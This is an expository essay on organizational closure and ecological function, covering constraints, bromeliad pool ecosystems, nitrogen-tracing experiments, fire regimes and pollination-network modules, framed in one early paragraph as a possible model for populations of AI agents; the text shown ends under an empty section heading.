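# Ecosystem Closure Without Individuality as a Model for Populations of AI Agents

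## What does it mean for a system to be organizationally closed?

In theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology, a system is organizationally closed when its parts produce, repair or replace one another, so that together they last longer than any of them would alone. A living organism is the standard example, and a forest seems to be another. Trees hold the soil they root in, fungi and bacteria break dead wood down into nutrients that the trees take up again, and the canopy keeps the ground damp enough for seedlings. The forest can outlast every tree in it, yet it has no brain, skin or caretaker, and it is hard to point to anything that maintains it.

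A similar puzzle arises for populations of AI agents, which are software systems built on AI models that pursue tasks using tools and often a memory. Many agents can work on the same files and send each other messages. If a forest can sustain itself with nobody in charge, perhaps such a population could too. Whether the comparison holds depends on what closure requires, which is much more than parts that help each other.

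The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another. Its more recent precursors are Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis ("self-making"), Robert Rosen's relational biology, and Stuart Kauffman's cycles of work and constraint. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Genealogies of organizational closure* and object that people often confuse closure with feedback loops, self-organization or biochemical cycles. Philosophers have applied a narrower concept than any of these to ecosystems, called closure of constraints, which Montévil and Mossio (2015) define formally in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*.

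### Processes and constraints

A process is a change or a flow, such as oxygen moving from the lungs to the tissues or one molecule turning into another. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and comes through it unaltered. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, set two conditions that a structure must meet to count as a constraint on a given process, over a given stretch of time:

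1. Conservation: the properties through which the structure acts on the process stay the same while the process runs.
2. Causal power: the process runs observably differently with the structure than without it.

Montévil and Mossio use the network of blood vessels as their worked example. The vessels make a difference because they carry oxygen along fixed channels to the neighbourhood of every cell, whereas without them it would spread through the body by diffusion. Their layout does not change in the time oxygen takes to get from the lungs to a cell. Montévil and Mossio also give the example of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction and has returned to its initial shape by the end of it. The molecule the enzyme works on does not meet the conservation condition, because the reaction consumes it.

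A structure is a constraint only on a particular process at a particular time scale. At another scale, the same structure may be something that a process builds or wears away. An enzyme changes briefly while it works, because it binds to its target and may gain or lose electrons, and over a long enough period it falls apart. Blood vessels stay fixed while blood circulates, but over longer periods the body grows new ones.

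Montévil and Mossio distinguish the heart's architecture from the chemical energy stored in its muscle cells. The architecture is the constraint. It consists of the fibres, the shape of the chambers and the electrical wiring, which turn chemical energy into a coordinated push, and it is approximately the same after a beat as before. The stored energy belongs to the process, and each beat uses some of it up. This distinction answers the objection that the heart cannot be a constraint because it seems to give energy to the blood and would therefore be altered.

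Constraints in this sense usually act on processes that would be physically possible without them. A reaction that an enzyme speeds up could in principle happen without the enzyme, but it might take centuries. The enzyme makes the reaction fast enough to be useful to the cell.

### How one constraint depends on another

Constraints decay, so anything that relies on them for long has to repair or replace them. When one constraint channels a process that produces, repairs or replaces another, the second depends on the first. The first is the enabling constraint (Montévil and Mossio call it "generative"), and the second is the dependent constraint.

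Ribosomes, the cell's machinery for building proteins, assemble an enzyme from amino acids by following a strand of messenger RNA. The assembly consumes neither the ribosomes nor the strand, so both are constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on both. The enzyme channels a reaction A → B at one time scale, τ₁, while the ribosomes channel the enzyme's assembly at another, τ₂. The enzyme is only a product at τ₂ and acts as a constraint only at τ₁. The definition of dependence combines the two scales.

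Dependence between constraints is a stronger relation than one step in a sequence needing the output of the step before. Suppose one enzyme makes a molecule that a second enzyme converts into something else. The second reaction depends on the first, but the enzymes, which are the constraints, do not depend on each other, because the first does not build or repair the second. By the same reasoning, stations on an assembly line do not depend on each other in this sense just because each hands its work to the next.

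Either of the two time scales can be the longer one. When the enabling process is slower, the dependent constraint looks stable because it changes slowly. An example of the reverse is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone mineralize. Mineralization takes longer than making the enzyme, so the body has to keep producing the enzyme to maintain a steady supply until mineralization is finished.

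### The closed set

With dependence in hand, the definition of closure is short. A set of constraints is closed if every member meets two conditions:

1. It depends directly on at least one other member of the set.
2. It enables at least one other member of the set, directly or indirectly.

Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not be divisible into two sets that are each closed, since otherwise two unrelated organisms would count as a single system.

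"Directly" means, roughly, that the enabling constraint acts on the last step in making the relevant feature. The shape of a finished enzyme depends directly on the proteins that handle it at the end of its maturation, and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, which acts earlier. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Each half relies on the other, but cooking and other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect and the group does not form one closed system in the strict sense. They think that only direct dependence fits the tight integration of living things, but concede that they offer no theoretical justification for giving it this role. The requirement matters to anyone who wants to apply closure to looser collectives than organisms, because many more systems would count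 as closed without it.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definition with a diagram of five constraints, C1 to C5. C2, C3 and C4 each depend on another constraint in the diagram and enable another, and these three form the closed set. C1 depends on another constraint in the diagram, but none of the others depends on C1. An abandoned spider's web is similar. The spider made it and it still stops flies, but it no longer does anything for the spider. C5 helps to maintain at least one of the others, but none of them maintains C5, so the reason it lasts has to be found outside the diagram. A hillside that steers rainwater towards a forest is a constraint of this sort, since the trees use the water but did not build the hill.

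Each member of a closed set must depend on another member and have another member depend on it. In a finite set, this requires some of the dependences to form a cycle. Having one dependence coming in and another going out is therefore not enough for membership, since the middle link of a one-way chain has both without being part of a closed set.

Such a circle must return to the time scale where it began, so, as Montévil and Mossio point out, a closed set must include both a slower process that maintains a faster constraint and a faster process that maintains a slower one. Nobody can therefore observe closure at a single moment. A biologist describing closure in an adult mammal would have to follow some constraints that act within a fraction of a second and others, such as those that maintain bone, that take a substantial part of the animal's life. Because no actual description of an organism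 is complete, Montévil and Mossio recommend ascribing closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the description at hand. For example, the heart and the lungs depend on each other, but the closed system is the whole animal. How far this rule also settles where one individual ends and the next begins is more contested.

### Water cycles, thermostats and flames

Many natural cycles are not organizationally closed. Mossio and colleagues use the water cycle as an example, as do Montévil and Mossio. Seas evaporate into clouds, clouds fall as rain, and rain runs through springs and rivers back to the sea. Each stage is the raw material of the next, and no stage stays unchanged while it channels another. The flow is shaped mainly by the ground and the sun, which are external conditions because they affect the cycle but owe their existence to something else. A river does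 carve the bed that guides it, but that is at most one structure and one flow sustaining each other, and closure requires several structures that maintain one another.

A system can have a lot of feedback and be very well regulated without being closed, though people also mistake feedback for closure. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, which affects its next reading. This loop changes the states of the parts, but the parts don't depend on it to exist. If the heating stays off for a year, the thermostat remains intact, and if it breaks, somebody from outside replaces it. Montévil and Mossio make a related point about computers, whose components do not disintegrate when the computer is taken apart. Most parts of an organism do decay once the rest stops maintaining them.

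Flames are harder to classify because a flame helps to maintain itself. It keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns, vaporizes more wax, and sets up a current of air that draws in oxygen and carries off the waste. Bénard cells, the patterns that appear in a liquid when heat from below passes a threshold, also help to maintain themselves. Billions of molecules begin to rotate together in hexagonal columns, and each column pulls surrounding molecules into its motion, which helps to keep up the flow it depends on. Mossio and colleagues call this minimal self-maintenance. A single structure acts as a constraint and thereby preserves the conditions for its own survival, whereas in a closed system no constraint can do this alone. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, still called flames closed, and listed differentiated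 parts as a further requirement for having functions. Later papers include differentiation in the definition of closure, and this later definition applies to the five-constraint diagram.

### What a closed system still needs from outside

An organizationally closed system can still exchange energy and matter with its surroundings. An animal eats, breathes and gives off heat, and it would die if it stopped. Only the constraints that channel this energy and matter form a closed circle. Montévil and Mossio therefore distinguish closure from independence. A closed system always depends on some external conditions, and some of these may themselves be constraints, like C5. A forest, for example, needs sunlight but does nothing to maintain the sun, and this has no bearing on whether it is closed.

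A closed set excludes much that interacts with it. An outside structure belongs to the set only if the system helps maintain the features through which that structure acts as a constraint. Merely affecting the structure is not enough, so a hillside does not become part of a herd that tramples it.

Closure therefore does not guarantee resilience. A closed system must do at least some of its own repair and replacement, but it can still depend on an outside supply that could end at any time, as any animal depends on oxygen.

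### Purpose and malfunction

Much of the philosophical interest in closure comes from a problem about the word "function". To say that the heart is there to pump blood is to explain a thing by its own effect, which looks backwards. It also implies that a heart ought to pump, and it is not obvious where in a physical world such a standard could come from. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, propose that a part of a system has a function if and only if three things are true:

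- the part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system;
- constraints that this organization exerts produce and maintain the part;
- the system is organizationally closed.

The heart meets all the conditions. Its pumping helps maintain the body by moving nutrients and waste and helping to stabilize temperature and acidity. The body in turn builds the heart and keeps it supplied. The body also consists of many structures that depend on one another in this way. Philosophers who attribute functions to species in an ecosystem apply the same test, with the ecosystem in place of the body.

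Closure gives the parts of a system a purpose without a designer. A body has a heart today because the heart pumped blood yesterday. If it hadn't, neither the body nor the heart would still exist. Pumping therefore helps explain why the heart is there, and no cause has to work backwards in time, because earlier beats explain the later heart. Closure also gives the parts a standard to meet. The body continues to exist only if its parts behave in certain ways, and Saborido and colleagues take these conditions of existence to be the norms for the parts.

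Some cases pass only some of the tests. Oxygen contributes to the body, but the body does not make it, so in the terms of the 2009 paper by Mossio and colleagues, oxygen is useful but has no function. The components of a flame also have no function, because the flame is not closed in the later sense. On this account, a heart malfunctions when the body still produces and maintains it, and is still closed as a whole, but the heart no longer makes its contribution.

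The heart also makes a thumping sound, which contributes nothing to the body's survival, but nobody would call the thump a malfunction. To distinguish a malfunction from an effect that has no function, the 2009 paper compares the individual with a class of similar systems and the ways in which members of that class can keep themselves going. Every viable way of being a human body needs a heart that pumps. A person who goes blind, however, can find other ways to get food and move about, so the eyes malfunction relative to the way of life that relied on them. This seems reasonable for humans, because there are many to compare. But the standard then depends on more than the individual system, and it is less clear how to apply it to a system that is the only one of its kind.

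### Two rival theories of function

The selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander among others defend, defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of it, so hearts are for pumping because pumping gave ancestors an advantage. The causal-role theory, which goes back to Robert Cummins, considers only the present and defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system that calls for explanation. Mossio and colleagues claim to combine what is right in each. They object that the selected-effects theory makes functions irrelevant to what a trait now does, since an organ that has lost its use keeps its function and a new trait that already helps to sustain its bearer has none. On the organizational account, the useless organ has no function and the new trait has one. They also object that the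 causal-role theory is too generous, because it counts the heart's thumping as a function just as much as its pumping once somebody sets out to explain the noises a chest makes. Defenders of causal roles tend to reply that a theory of function need not distinguish the two, and that which capacity matters depends on the question one is asking. The choice of theory matters for forests, which do not obviously reproduce and compete as organisms do. A theory that needs a history of selection therefore has trouble giving their parts functions within the forest as a whole. The organizational account avoids this problem because it needs only closure.

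The organizational account has its own hard case in reproduction. The body that produces semen does not need it to survive, and the offspring that would not exist without it did not produce it, so neither body is closed with respect to semen. Saborido and colleagues respond that the organization being maintained can outlast a single organism. They count parent and offspring as stages of one organization because it passes causally from parent to offspring through a material connection. Critics reply that an account spanning generations has become another historical theory, with no clear advantage over selected effects. This objection has some force for semen but much less for hearts, which help maintain the body that produces them within a single lifetime.

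## How do species maintain one another's conditions in a closed ecosystem?

In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani extended the organizational account of function from organisms to ecosystems. Ecologists use the word "function" in several senses. It can refer to anything that happens between two species, to the working of a whole ecosystem, or to a benefit that people get from it, such as clean water. The 2014 definition concerns the role of a part within the whole, as when an ecologist says that fungi have the function of breaking down dead wood. It defines an ecological function as a precise effect that an item of biodiversity has on an ecosystem's flow of matter and energy. The item must produce this effect by acting as a constraint that belongs to a closed set of constraints within the ecosystem.

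An "item of biodiversity" can be an organism, a population, or a functional group, which is a set of species that do roughly the same job. The process is the flow of matter and energy, and an item constrains it by channeling it, as blood vessels channel oxygen. Closure has the same definition as it does for organisms, so each constraint must depend on another constraint in the set and enable another.

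The word "precise" excludes effects that are too general. For example, a shrub might make the soil slightly better for every plant with similar needs. This helps the shrub along with the others, but it doesn't sustain the shrub in particular. The theory's defenders concede that such a species does not clearly contribute to its own maintenance. They attribute functions only to effects that differ from one member to the next, as photosynthesis differs from decomposition.

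### Following a carbon atom

Plants, as producers, constrain the flow of carbon by narrowing its possible paths. A carbon atom in a molecule of carbon dioxide can drift almost anywhere in the air. When a plant absorbs the molecule, photosynthesis builds the atom into a sugar and later, perhaps, into a leaf, where it has far fewer places to go. Plants depend on decomposers to supply nitrogen and other nutrients in a form they can use, and enable consumers, which cannot make their own food.

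A caterpillar eats the leaf and a bird eats the caterpillar, so the carbon atom ends up in the bird's wing muscle. Consumers like these channel carbon from plant tissue into animal tissue. They depend on producers for matter and energy, and so indirectly on the decomposers that producers rely on. They also enable the decomposers, which feed on their droppings and carcasses.

When the bird dies, bacteria and fungi break down its body. These decomposers constrain the carbon once more, and in doing so release nutrients that plants take up through their roots. The decomposers depend on both other groups for dead matter, and they enable the producers. The carbon atom probably returns to the air when a fungus respires it, though it could have left much earlier, because plants and animals respire too.

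In a closed ecosystem, each of the three groups helps to keep the others in existence. Closure does not require this particular atom to come back, since it could blow to another continent and a different atom could take its place in the next leaf. A returning flow would not be enough for closure anyway, as the water cycle shows.

A plant can be a constraint on the flow of carbon, even though it consists largely of carbon, because a constraint only has to stay the same on the time scale of the process it affects. A leaf is practically unchanged by capturing one molecule of carbon dioxide, so it meets the conservation condition for that reaction. Over a whole season, however, the leaf is a product of the carbon flow. When a caterpillar eats the leaf, the leaf is raw material, like the molecule that an enzyme works on. For plant-eating animals, the constraint therefore has to be something that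 survives the eating, such as the plant population.

A more serious difficulty is that closure requires direct dependence, a requirement that Montévil and Mossio's hunters and cooks seemed to fail. Digestion comes between photosynthesis and the upkeep of a caterpillar, much as cooking came between the hunt and the upkeep of the group. The carbon example seems to satisfy the strict definition only if one treats each group as a single constraint and ignores the processes inside its members. This is reasonable, since ecologists routinely draw food webs this way. But it makes closure coarser in an ecosystem than in a cell, where one can identify the molecule that does the building.

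### A pool inside a plant

Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani developed their definition using a much smaller ecosystem, the pool of water inside a bromeliad. Bromeliads are a family of mostly tropical American plants that includes the pineapple. In many species, the leaves overlap tightly enough at the base to hold rainwater and dead leaves from the trees above. Christopher Lean, a philosopher of ecology, thinks that clusters of species as tightly connected as those in the pool are the exception.

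*Understorey environments influence functional diversity in tank-bromeliad ecosystems* (Brouard, Céréghino and colleagues, 2012) describes the feeding roles in these ecosystems. Some invertebrates chew the fallen leaves. Scraps and droppings wash down into the pools, where filter feeders sift fine particles from the water and collectors gather them from the debris. Predators eat the other animals. Bacteria and other microbes break down what remains, and the plant absorbs some of the nutrients.

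Under the 2014 definition, the plant constrains the flow of water and litter by holding them in one place, and this enables everything that lives in the pool. The animals and microbes constrain the breakdown of the litter, which enables the plant. The pool's dependence on the plant is easy to confirm, because the pool cannot outlast the leaves that hold it. *Loss of phytotelmata due to an invasive bromeliad-eating weevil* (Cooper, Frank and Cave, 2013) describes how a beetle destroys such pools by eating the plants.

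The bromeliad is a less clear case than the carbon example because much of the food in its pool comes from outside. Brouard and colleagues sampled 171 plants of six species in French Guiana, at sites from dark forest to an exposed granite summit. Average water per plant ranged from about 8 millilitres in one species to 134 in another. The water in the forest species *Guzmania lingulata*, which received about 16% of full light, held roughly nine times as many debris particles as the water in *Catopsis berteroniana* on the summit, which received about 72%. Food webs in the shade depended mainly on this debris, while algae in the sun were plentiful enough to support animals without it.

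So in the shade, trees outside the pool are its main producers. Their litter is an external condition for the pool, much as sunlight is for a forest, unless we define the system to include the trees. Together, the bromeliad and its inhabitants plausibly maintain the container and the supply of nutrients, but only a small part of the carbon supply. In the sun, algae inside the pool do more of the producing.

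The pools also show why it makes sense to treat functional groups, rather than particular species, as the constraints. Louca, Jacques and colleagues sequenced DNA from the debris in 31 bromeliads on the Brazilian coast (*Functional structure of the bromeliad tank microbiome is strongly shaped by local geochemical conditions*, 2017). Each plant held about 600 to 800 identifiable types of microbe, but only 35 types occurred in all of the plants, and any two plants shared only about 30% to 45% of their types. Yet the genes for different kinds of metabolism appeared in similar proportions from plant to plant, so different microbes seem to fill the same roles in different pools.

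### What the nitrogen experiments show

The other half of the exchange, in which the inhabitants feed the plant, is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from experiments on nitrogen, which all plants need and is often scarce where bromeliads grow. In *Bromeliad-living spiders improve host plant nutrition and growth*, Romero, Mazzafera and colleagues (2006) studied the ground-living bromeliad *Bromelia balansae* and the jumping spider *Psecas chapoda*, which hunts and breeds on it. This bromeliad has no proper pool and retains only a few millilitres of rain, so it is similar to the 2014 example but not an instance of it.

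In a greenhouse, they raised fruit flies on yeast enriched with nitrogen-15, a rare but harmless form of nitrogen that a laboratory can trace. They fed the flies to spiders kept in jars and, every two days for 48 days, placed either spider droppings, the remains of eaten flies or whole dead flies in the centre of young bromeliads. Each treatment used five plants. The share of a plant's nitrogen that came from the added material is the leaves' excess of nitrogen-15 over its normal level, divided by the same excess in the material. For droppings, the leaves contained 1.558% nitrogen-15 against 0.370% in untreated plants, and the droppings contained 8.395% against a normal 0.371%:

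(1.558 − 0.370) / (8.395 − 0.371) ≈ 0.15

Spider droppings supplied about 15% of the plants' nitrogen, and the remains of eaten flies supplied another 3%, for a total of 18% from the spiders' activity. Whole dead flies supplied only 6%, so spiders appear to make the nitrogen in flies more available to the plants by digesting them.

This establishes that nitrogen can pass from spider waste into the plant. It is weaker evidence of how much nitrogen plants get this way in nature, since the experimenters decided how much waste each plant received. Romero and colleagues suspect that the natural share is higher, because wild plants also accumulate silk, dead eggs and shed skins for years.

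They then tested whether the spiders affect the plants' growth. They put 32 potted bromeliads outdoors on iron stands for a year. Sixteen had their leaf tips touching wild bromeliads, and spiders soon moved in. The other 16 stood apart, on stands with legs coated in sticky resin, and the researchers removed any spider that got through. New leaves grew 15% longer on the plants with spiders (P = 0.023). These leaves also had a higher proportion of nitrogen-15, as expected if some of their nitrogen had passed through animals. The length of mature leaves and the number of leaves did not differ significantly between the groups.

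Nutrition is a more likely explanation than spiders eating pests, because the researchers found no detectable damage from plant-eating animals in either group. However, the resin would also have stopped other crawling animals, so some of the effect may be due to them.

These results support one part of the case for closure, that the plant's growth depends on the spider. The plant can live without the spider, but an enabling constraint only has to help maintain another constraint, not be essential to it. The case that the spider depends on the plant rests on field observations that, in several regions of South America, the spider spends its whole life cycle on this one plant species.

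The evidence is weakest on whether nitrogen from the spiders helps maintain the features of the plant that the spiders need, as it must if the two are to sustain each other. Longer leaves may well shelter more spiders, but the experiment did not test this. Its plants had grown for about two and a half years without any contact with spiders, yet spiders rapidly colonized them, so a well-watered bromeliad can evidently grow suitable leaves without the spiders' help. The spiders' nitrogen might matter more over several generations of leaves in the poor, acidic soils where the plant normally lives.

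Studies of bromeliads with real pools also support this. Brouard and colleagues report an earlier study by Ngai and Srivastava in which predators increased the nutrients that reached the plant. Many insects that feed on debris live in the water only as larvae, and they take nitrogen with them when they fly off as adults. Predators eat some of the larvae first, which keeps their nitrogen in the pool. Leroy and colleagues found that bromeliads took up more nitrogen when their pools held more species of invertebrates.

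Some inhabitants may instead deprive the plant of nitrogen. Louca and colleagues found genes for every step of denitrification, the conversion of nitrate into nitrogen gas, in all their bromeliads. If the microbes use these genes, they draw energy from nitrate and release nitrogen into the air, where the plant cannot use it. The size of any loss is unknown, because genes show what microbes could do and not how fast they do it. Even so, a species that lives in the pool doesn't necessarily help maintain it.

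### Fire, lightning and other non-living parts

The 2014 definition mentions only items of biodiversity, which leaves out the non-living structures that organisms make. Biologists readily say what a honeybee nest is for, even though the nest itself has no living cells. In 2020 El-Hani and Nunes-Neto extended the theory to non-living items, provided they act as constraints and belong to the closure. A beaver dam would qualify if the wetland it creates supports the beavers that repair it. El-Hani and Nunes-Neto also applied the idea to marine algae that influence clouds and, through them, the climate. If the resulting climate in turn favours the algae, the clouds are part of the closure.

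Fire is harder to classify. Pausas and Bond (2020) describe wildfire as recycling plant matter by burning living and dead vegetation and turning part of it into ash and other forms that plants can take up. Fire thus does part of what decomposers do, though it also removes nutrients through smoke and runoff. In some savannas, the plants dry into good fuel and regrow quickly after a burn. They influence how often the land burns, and their regrowth depends on the burning. Under the theory, fire is part of the savanna's closure and has a function when both of these conditions hold. If the plants don't influence the fires, fire is an external condition, even if the plants benefit from it.

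A single fire is a process that ends within hours or days. Only the fire regime, the typical frequency and intensity of fires in a place, lasts long enough to act as a constraint on vegetation growth. Closure then depends on whether the plants help maintain that regime.

Species rarely maintain one another's conditions alone. Fire regimes, for example, depend on climate and atmospheric composition as well as vegetation type (Belcher 2020, *Quantifying the Pyrocene*). The theory's defenders reply that fire has a function if it is at least partly under biological control. This seems too generous, because all wildfires burn plants, so vegetation always has some influence on them. A stricter test would be whether the plants sustain the particular features of the fire regime they depend on, such as an interval between fires that gives them time to set seed. Adaptation to fire is not enough to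 show closure either. *The role of fire on Earth* describes fire as an evolutionary force in many plant and animal lineages, but this concerns fire's effect on living things, and closure also requires living things to help maintain the fire regime.

The same condition distinguishes certain bacteria from lightning, although both supply plants with nitrogen. Plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. The bacteria convert it into compounds that plants can use, and so does lightning, whose heat makes nitrogen combine with oxygen. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh objects that if the bacteria have a function in the ecosystem, lightning should have one too, since it makes the same contribution.

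On the organizational theory, only the bacteria have the function of supplying nitrogen. Many of them live in plant roots and feed on sugars from the plant, so the nitrogen they supply helps sustain their own food source. This is part of the reason the bacteria are there. Lightning also supplies nitrogen, but it would strike over bare rock too, and its effect on plants doesn't help explain why it occurs. It resembles the constraint C5 in Montévil and Mossio's diagram, which supports the closed set and receives nothing from it. When lightning starts a savanna fire, the spark comes from outside the closure and the fuel comes from within it.

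This departs from how many ecologists speak. Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard, who defend a rival theory of ecological function, object that ecologists include disturbances such as fire in the dynamics of an ecosystem whether or not organisms control them. But an external condition can be very important to the dynamics and still have no function. Lightning supplies some of a field's nitrogen, so an ecologist measuring the total supply should count it. The distinction is useful for working out which parts of that supply would fail if the living community failed. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) supports a similar standard of usefulness, under which a theory's description of functions is adequate if it gives a better understanding of the phenomenon under study.

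### Roles as by-products

The bacteria in the roots fix nitrogen and supply it to a plant that feeds them in return. They do not do this for the good of the savanna. Like the other members of a closed ecosystem, they act in ways that have helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The closure is diffuse in the sense that many separate populations carry out the maintenance and none of them works to maintain the whole. If the effects of these activities happen to sustain one another, that is enough for a role to exist.

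The spider and the bromeliad illustrate this. A spider has to get rid of waste nitrogen wherever it lives, and it lives on this plant because the leaves offer shelter and places to hunt and breed. According to Romero and colleagues, the bromeliad has no obvious adaptation for obtaining nutrients directly from animals, unlike some carnivorous relatives that attract and digest insects. Its thorny leaves still protect the spiders. Predators in a pool likewise keep nitrogen near the plant simply by eating larvae that would otherwise have flown off with it as adults.

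El-Hani and Nunes-Neto explain such roles in two parts. Natural selection on populations, together with other evolutionary processes, explains why spiders, flowers and nitrogen-fixing bacteria have their traits. Many of these traits are older than the ecosystem they now belong to. Closure explains why some of their effects count as functions in that ecosystem, because those effects help sustain the populations that produce them. This does not require any ecosystem to have outcompeted another.

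An ecosystem's organization arises from the interactions of its populations, so the populations come first in the explanation. The order is reversed for an organism, because natural selection can act on organisms only if they already maintain themselves and reproduce. This difference is one reason the theory's defenders can attribute functions to an ecosystem's parts while agreeing that the ecosystem itself typically lacks agency.

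A species' role can be a by-product without being a coincidence. Plants and their pollinators stabilize each other's populations, and once they live together, selection can adapt each to the other, which may fit their roles together more closely over time. But selection still favours whatever helps a population leave descendants, even when that harms the rest of the system. A microbe that gains energy by turning a bromeliad's nitrate into gas can flourish in the plant's pool for as long as the plant survives the loss.

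## Are real ecosystems closed, or only a few small ones?

A bromeliad pool is one of the most clearly defined ecosystems, with a container, a handful of feeding roles and an obvious end when the plant dies. Christopher Lean argued in 2021 that such cases are exceptions. He thinks closure occurs mainly where a couple of populations live close together, and that it becomes less likely as an ecosystem gets larger, more complex and more open. If he is right, the theory applies to only a few unusual ecosystems and is of little use for studying forests or grasslands.

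### Species that arrive by chance

Lean's argument is part of a dispute more than a century old. In 1916 the ecologist Frederic Clements likened a plant community to an organism that grows towards maturity. Ten years later Henry Gleason argued that species spread independently and live together wherever conditions happen to suit them. In the 1950s and 1960s many ecologists worked with equilibrium models, in which interactions between populations hold a community's composition steady. Non-equilibrium models, which became prominent in the 1980s and 1990s, give more weight to history, chance and migration from elsewhere.

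Lean thinks closure makes sense only on the equilibrium picture. In an open community, species keep coming and going. Each change can alter which roles exist, as well as which species fill them, so no set of roles lasts long enough to maintain itself.

El-Hani and Nunes-Neto reply that how species came to live together is a separate question from whether they now depend on one another. For example, a bee and a flower that reached the same valley by accident can still come to rely on each other. Gleason's followers explained arrivals by migration and chance, but they did not deny that species interact once they have settled. The ecologist Mark Vellend later grouped the processes that shape communities into four: selection (some species do better than others under local conditions), drift (random changes in numbers), speciation and dispersal. Selection in this sense includes the effects that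 species have on one another.

This reply defeats the claim that closure presupposes equilibrium. How often species that meet by chance form a closed set is still an open question, and El-Hani and Nunes-Neto agree that it is an empirical one. Turnover need not break a closed set if newcomers take over the roles of the species they replace. The bromeliad microbes give some support for this, since different pools contain different microbes with similar proportions of metabolic genes. But a partnership also has to last long enough for its slowest repairs to happen. If the roles change every few years, a dependence that takes decades to complete will never be completed, and the set will not close.

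### How much of the ecosystem has to belong?

Lean also doubts that ecosystems are closed because so much crosses their borders. The theory's defenders reply that closure only has to cover some of the constraints that affect a system. They object that critics make this requirement look harder to meet than it is by describing closure as a loop of causes and effects and hardly mentioning constraints.

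The definition of closure allows outside influences, so an ecosystem doesn't fail the test just because rain, migrants or nutrients come in from outside. But if a closed set can leave out most of what affects it, a forest with hundreds of species might contain one closed set of five. That would be enough to give those five species functions, but not to justify saying that the forest maintains itself. Asking whether an ecosystem is closed therefore means asking both whether it contains a closed set and how much of the ecosystem that set includes.

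El-Hani and Nunes-Neto propose comparing ecosystems by their degree of closure, using a measure based on the number of constraints that are both enabling and dependent. A bromeliad pool might score high for its size, while a loose collection of roadside plants might score low.

The measure is too crude. It counts the middle links of a one-way chain, because they are both enabling and dependent, even though the chain contains no circle. Counting only constraints that belong to a circle would be better. A raw count also ignores the size of the system. Six mutually dependent constraints get the same score in a system of eight constraints as in a system of eighty, although the first system does much more of its own maintenance. Dividing by the total number of constraints would help, but that total depends on how finely the ecologist divides the system. Counting "plants" as one constraint gives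 a different share from counting each species separately.

Montévil and Mossio introduced the related idea of a tendency to closure to describe organisms that depend on each other. A lichen consists of a fungus and an alga or bacterium. The fungus provides shelter, its partner provides food, and each also does a lot to maintain itself. Neither is strictly closed, because they rely on each other, but each has a tendency to closure within the lichen, which is the larger closed system.

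El-Hani and Nunes-Neto extend this to ecosystems. They suggest that a cluster of species can have a tendency to closure if its members depend mainly on one another, even if they also depend on species in other clusters. This would let them attribute functions to species within the cluster without showing that the whole ecosystem is a single closed system. But a lichen partner tends to closure as part of a larger system that is closed. If the network around a cluster is not closed, the cluster depends on outside species for some of its maintenance, and no larger closed system contains both. Ecologists could still describe the cluster as cohesive, but they would need a separate reason to say that its members have functions.

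### Clusters in pollination networks

The theory's defenders use modularity analysis to find such clusters. A module is a group of species with more connections to each other than to species outside the group. The best-known such analysis, *The modularity of pollination networks* (Olesen, Bascompte and colleagues, 2007), covers 51 networks of plants and the animals that visit their flowers, with almost 10,000 species and 20,000 links in total.

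Of the 51 networks, 29 (57%) were significantly modular. Every network with more than 150 species was modular, and none with fewer than 50 was. The modular networks had between 5 and 19 modules, averaging about nine. On average, 60% of the links in these networks joined species in the same module. The average module had 32 species, 26 pollinators and 6 plants, though sizes varied widely.

These numbers count against one part of Lean's picture, because groups of closely connected species also occur outside small places with two or three populations. Only 21 of the 254 modules consisted of a single plant and a single pollinator with no other links. The groups seem to be more common in large networks, though this may be partly because small networks give a statistical test too little data to detect them.

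Olesen and colleagues also classified each species by how well connected it was within its own module and how widely its links were spread over other modules:

| Role | Connections | Share of species |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral species | Few links, nearly all within their own module | 85% |
| Connectors | Links to several modules | 11% |
| Module hubs | Many links within their own module | 3% |
| Network hubs | Many links both within and between modules | 1% |

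Plants were the strongest module hubs. The connectors were mainly beetles, flies and small to medium-sized bees. Most pollinators that were network hubs were social bees, such as honeybees and bumblebees, or large solitary bees. Losing a module hub might break up its module with little effect elsewhere. Losing connectors might split the network into isolated modules, with little change inside each one.

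El-Hani and Nunes-Neto treat modules as places to look for closed sets, but frequent interaction alone doesn't make a module closed. A link in a pollination network means that an animal visited a flower or carried its pollen. It doesn't establish that the animal needs that plant to live, or that the plant needs that animal to reproduce, since some bees take nectar without pollinating the flower.

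About 11% of the modules were star-shaped, with one generalist species, usually a plant, linked to between 3 and 51 pollinators that had no other partners. Each pollinator may depend heavily on the plant, but the plant could probably lose any one of them with little harm. The circle of dependence is plausible only if the pollinators count as a single constraint. Pollination networks also leave out the soil, the decomposers that release the plants' nutrients, and everything that eats the plants. About 14% of the modules had no links to the rest of their network, but their species could still depend on things outside the module in these other ways.

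The boundaries of modules also depend on what ecologists record and how they analyse it. *Constructing more comprehensive pollination networks* compares networks for one wetland community built from daytime visits, from pollen found on insects by day and by night, and from combinations of these. The number of modules ranged from five to nine. With daytime visits alone, one species was a network hub. Adding daytime pollen left no hub, and adding night-time pollen as well made a different species the hub. As for the analysis, *Detecting modules in quantitative bipartite networks* (2013) lists the study by Olesen and colleagues among those that used an approach adapted from networks with only one kind of member, and recommends treating plants and pollinators as two kinds from the start. These differences don't make modules arbitrary, but they do mean that an ecologist can't find the boundary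 of a closed set just by looking at a diagram of who visits whom.

### From a module to a closed set

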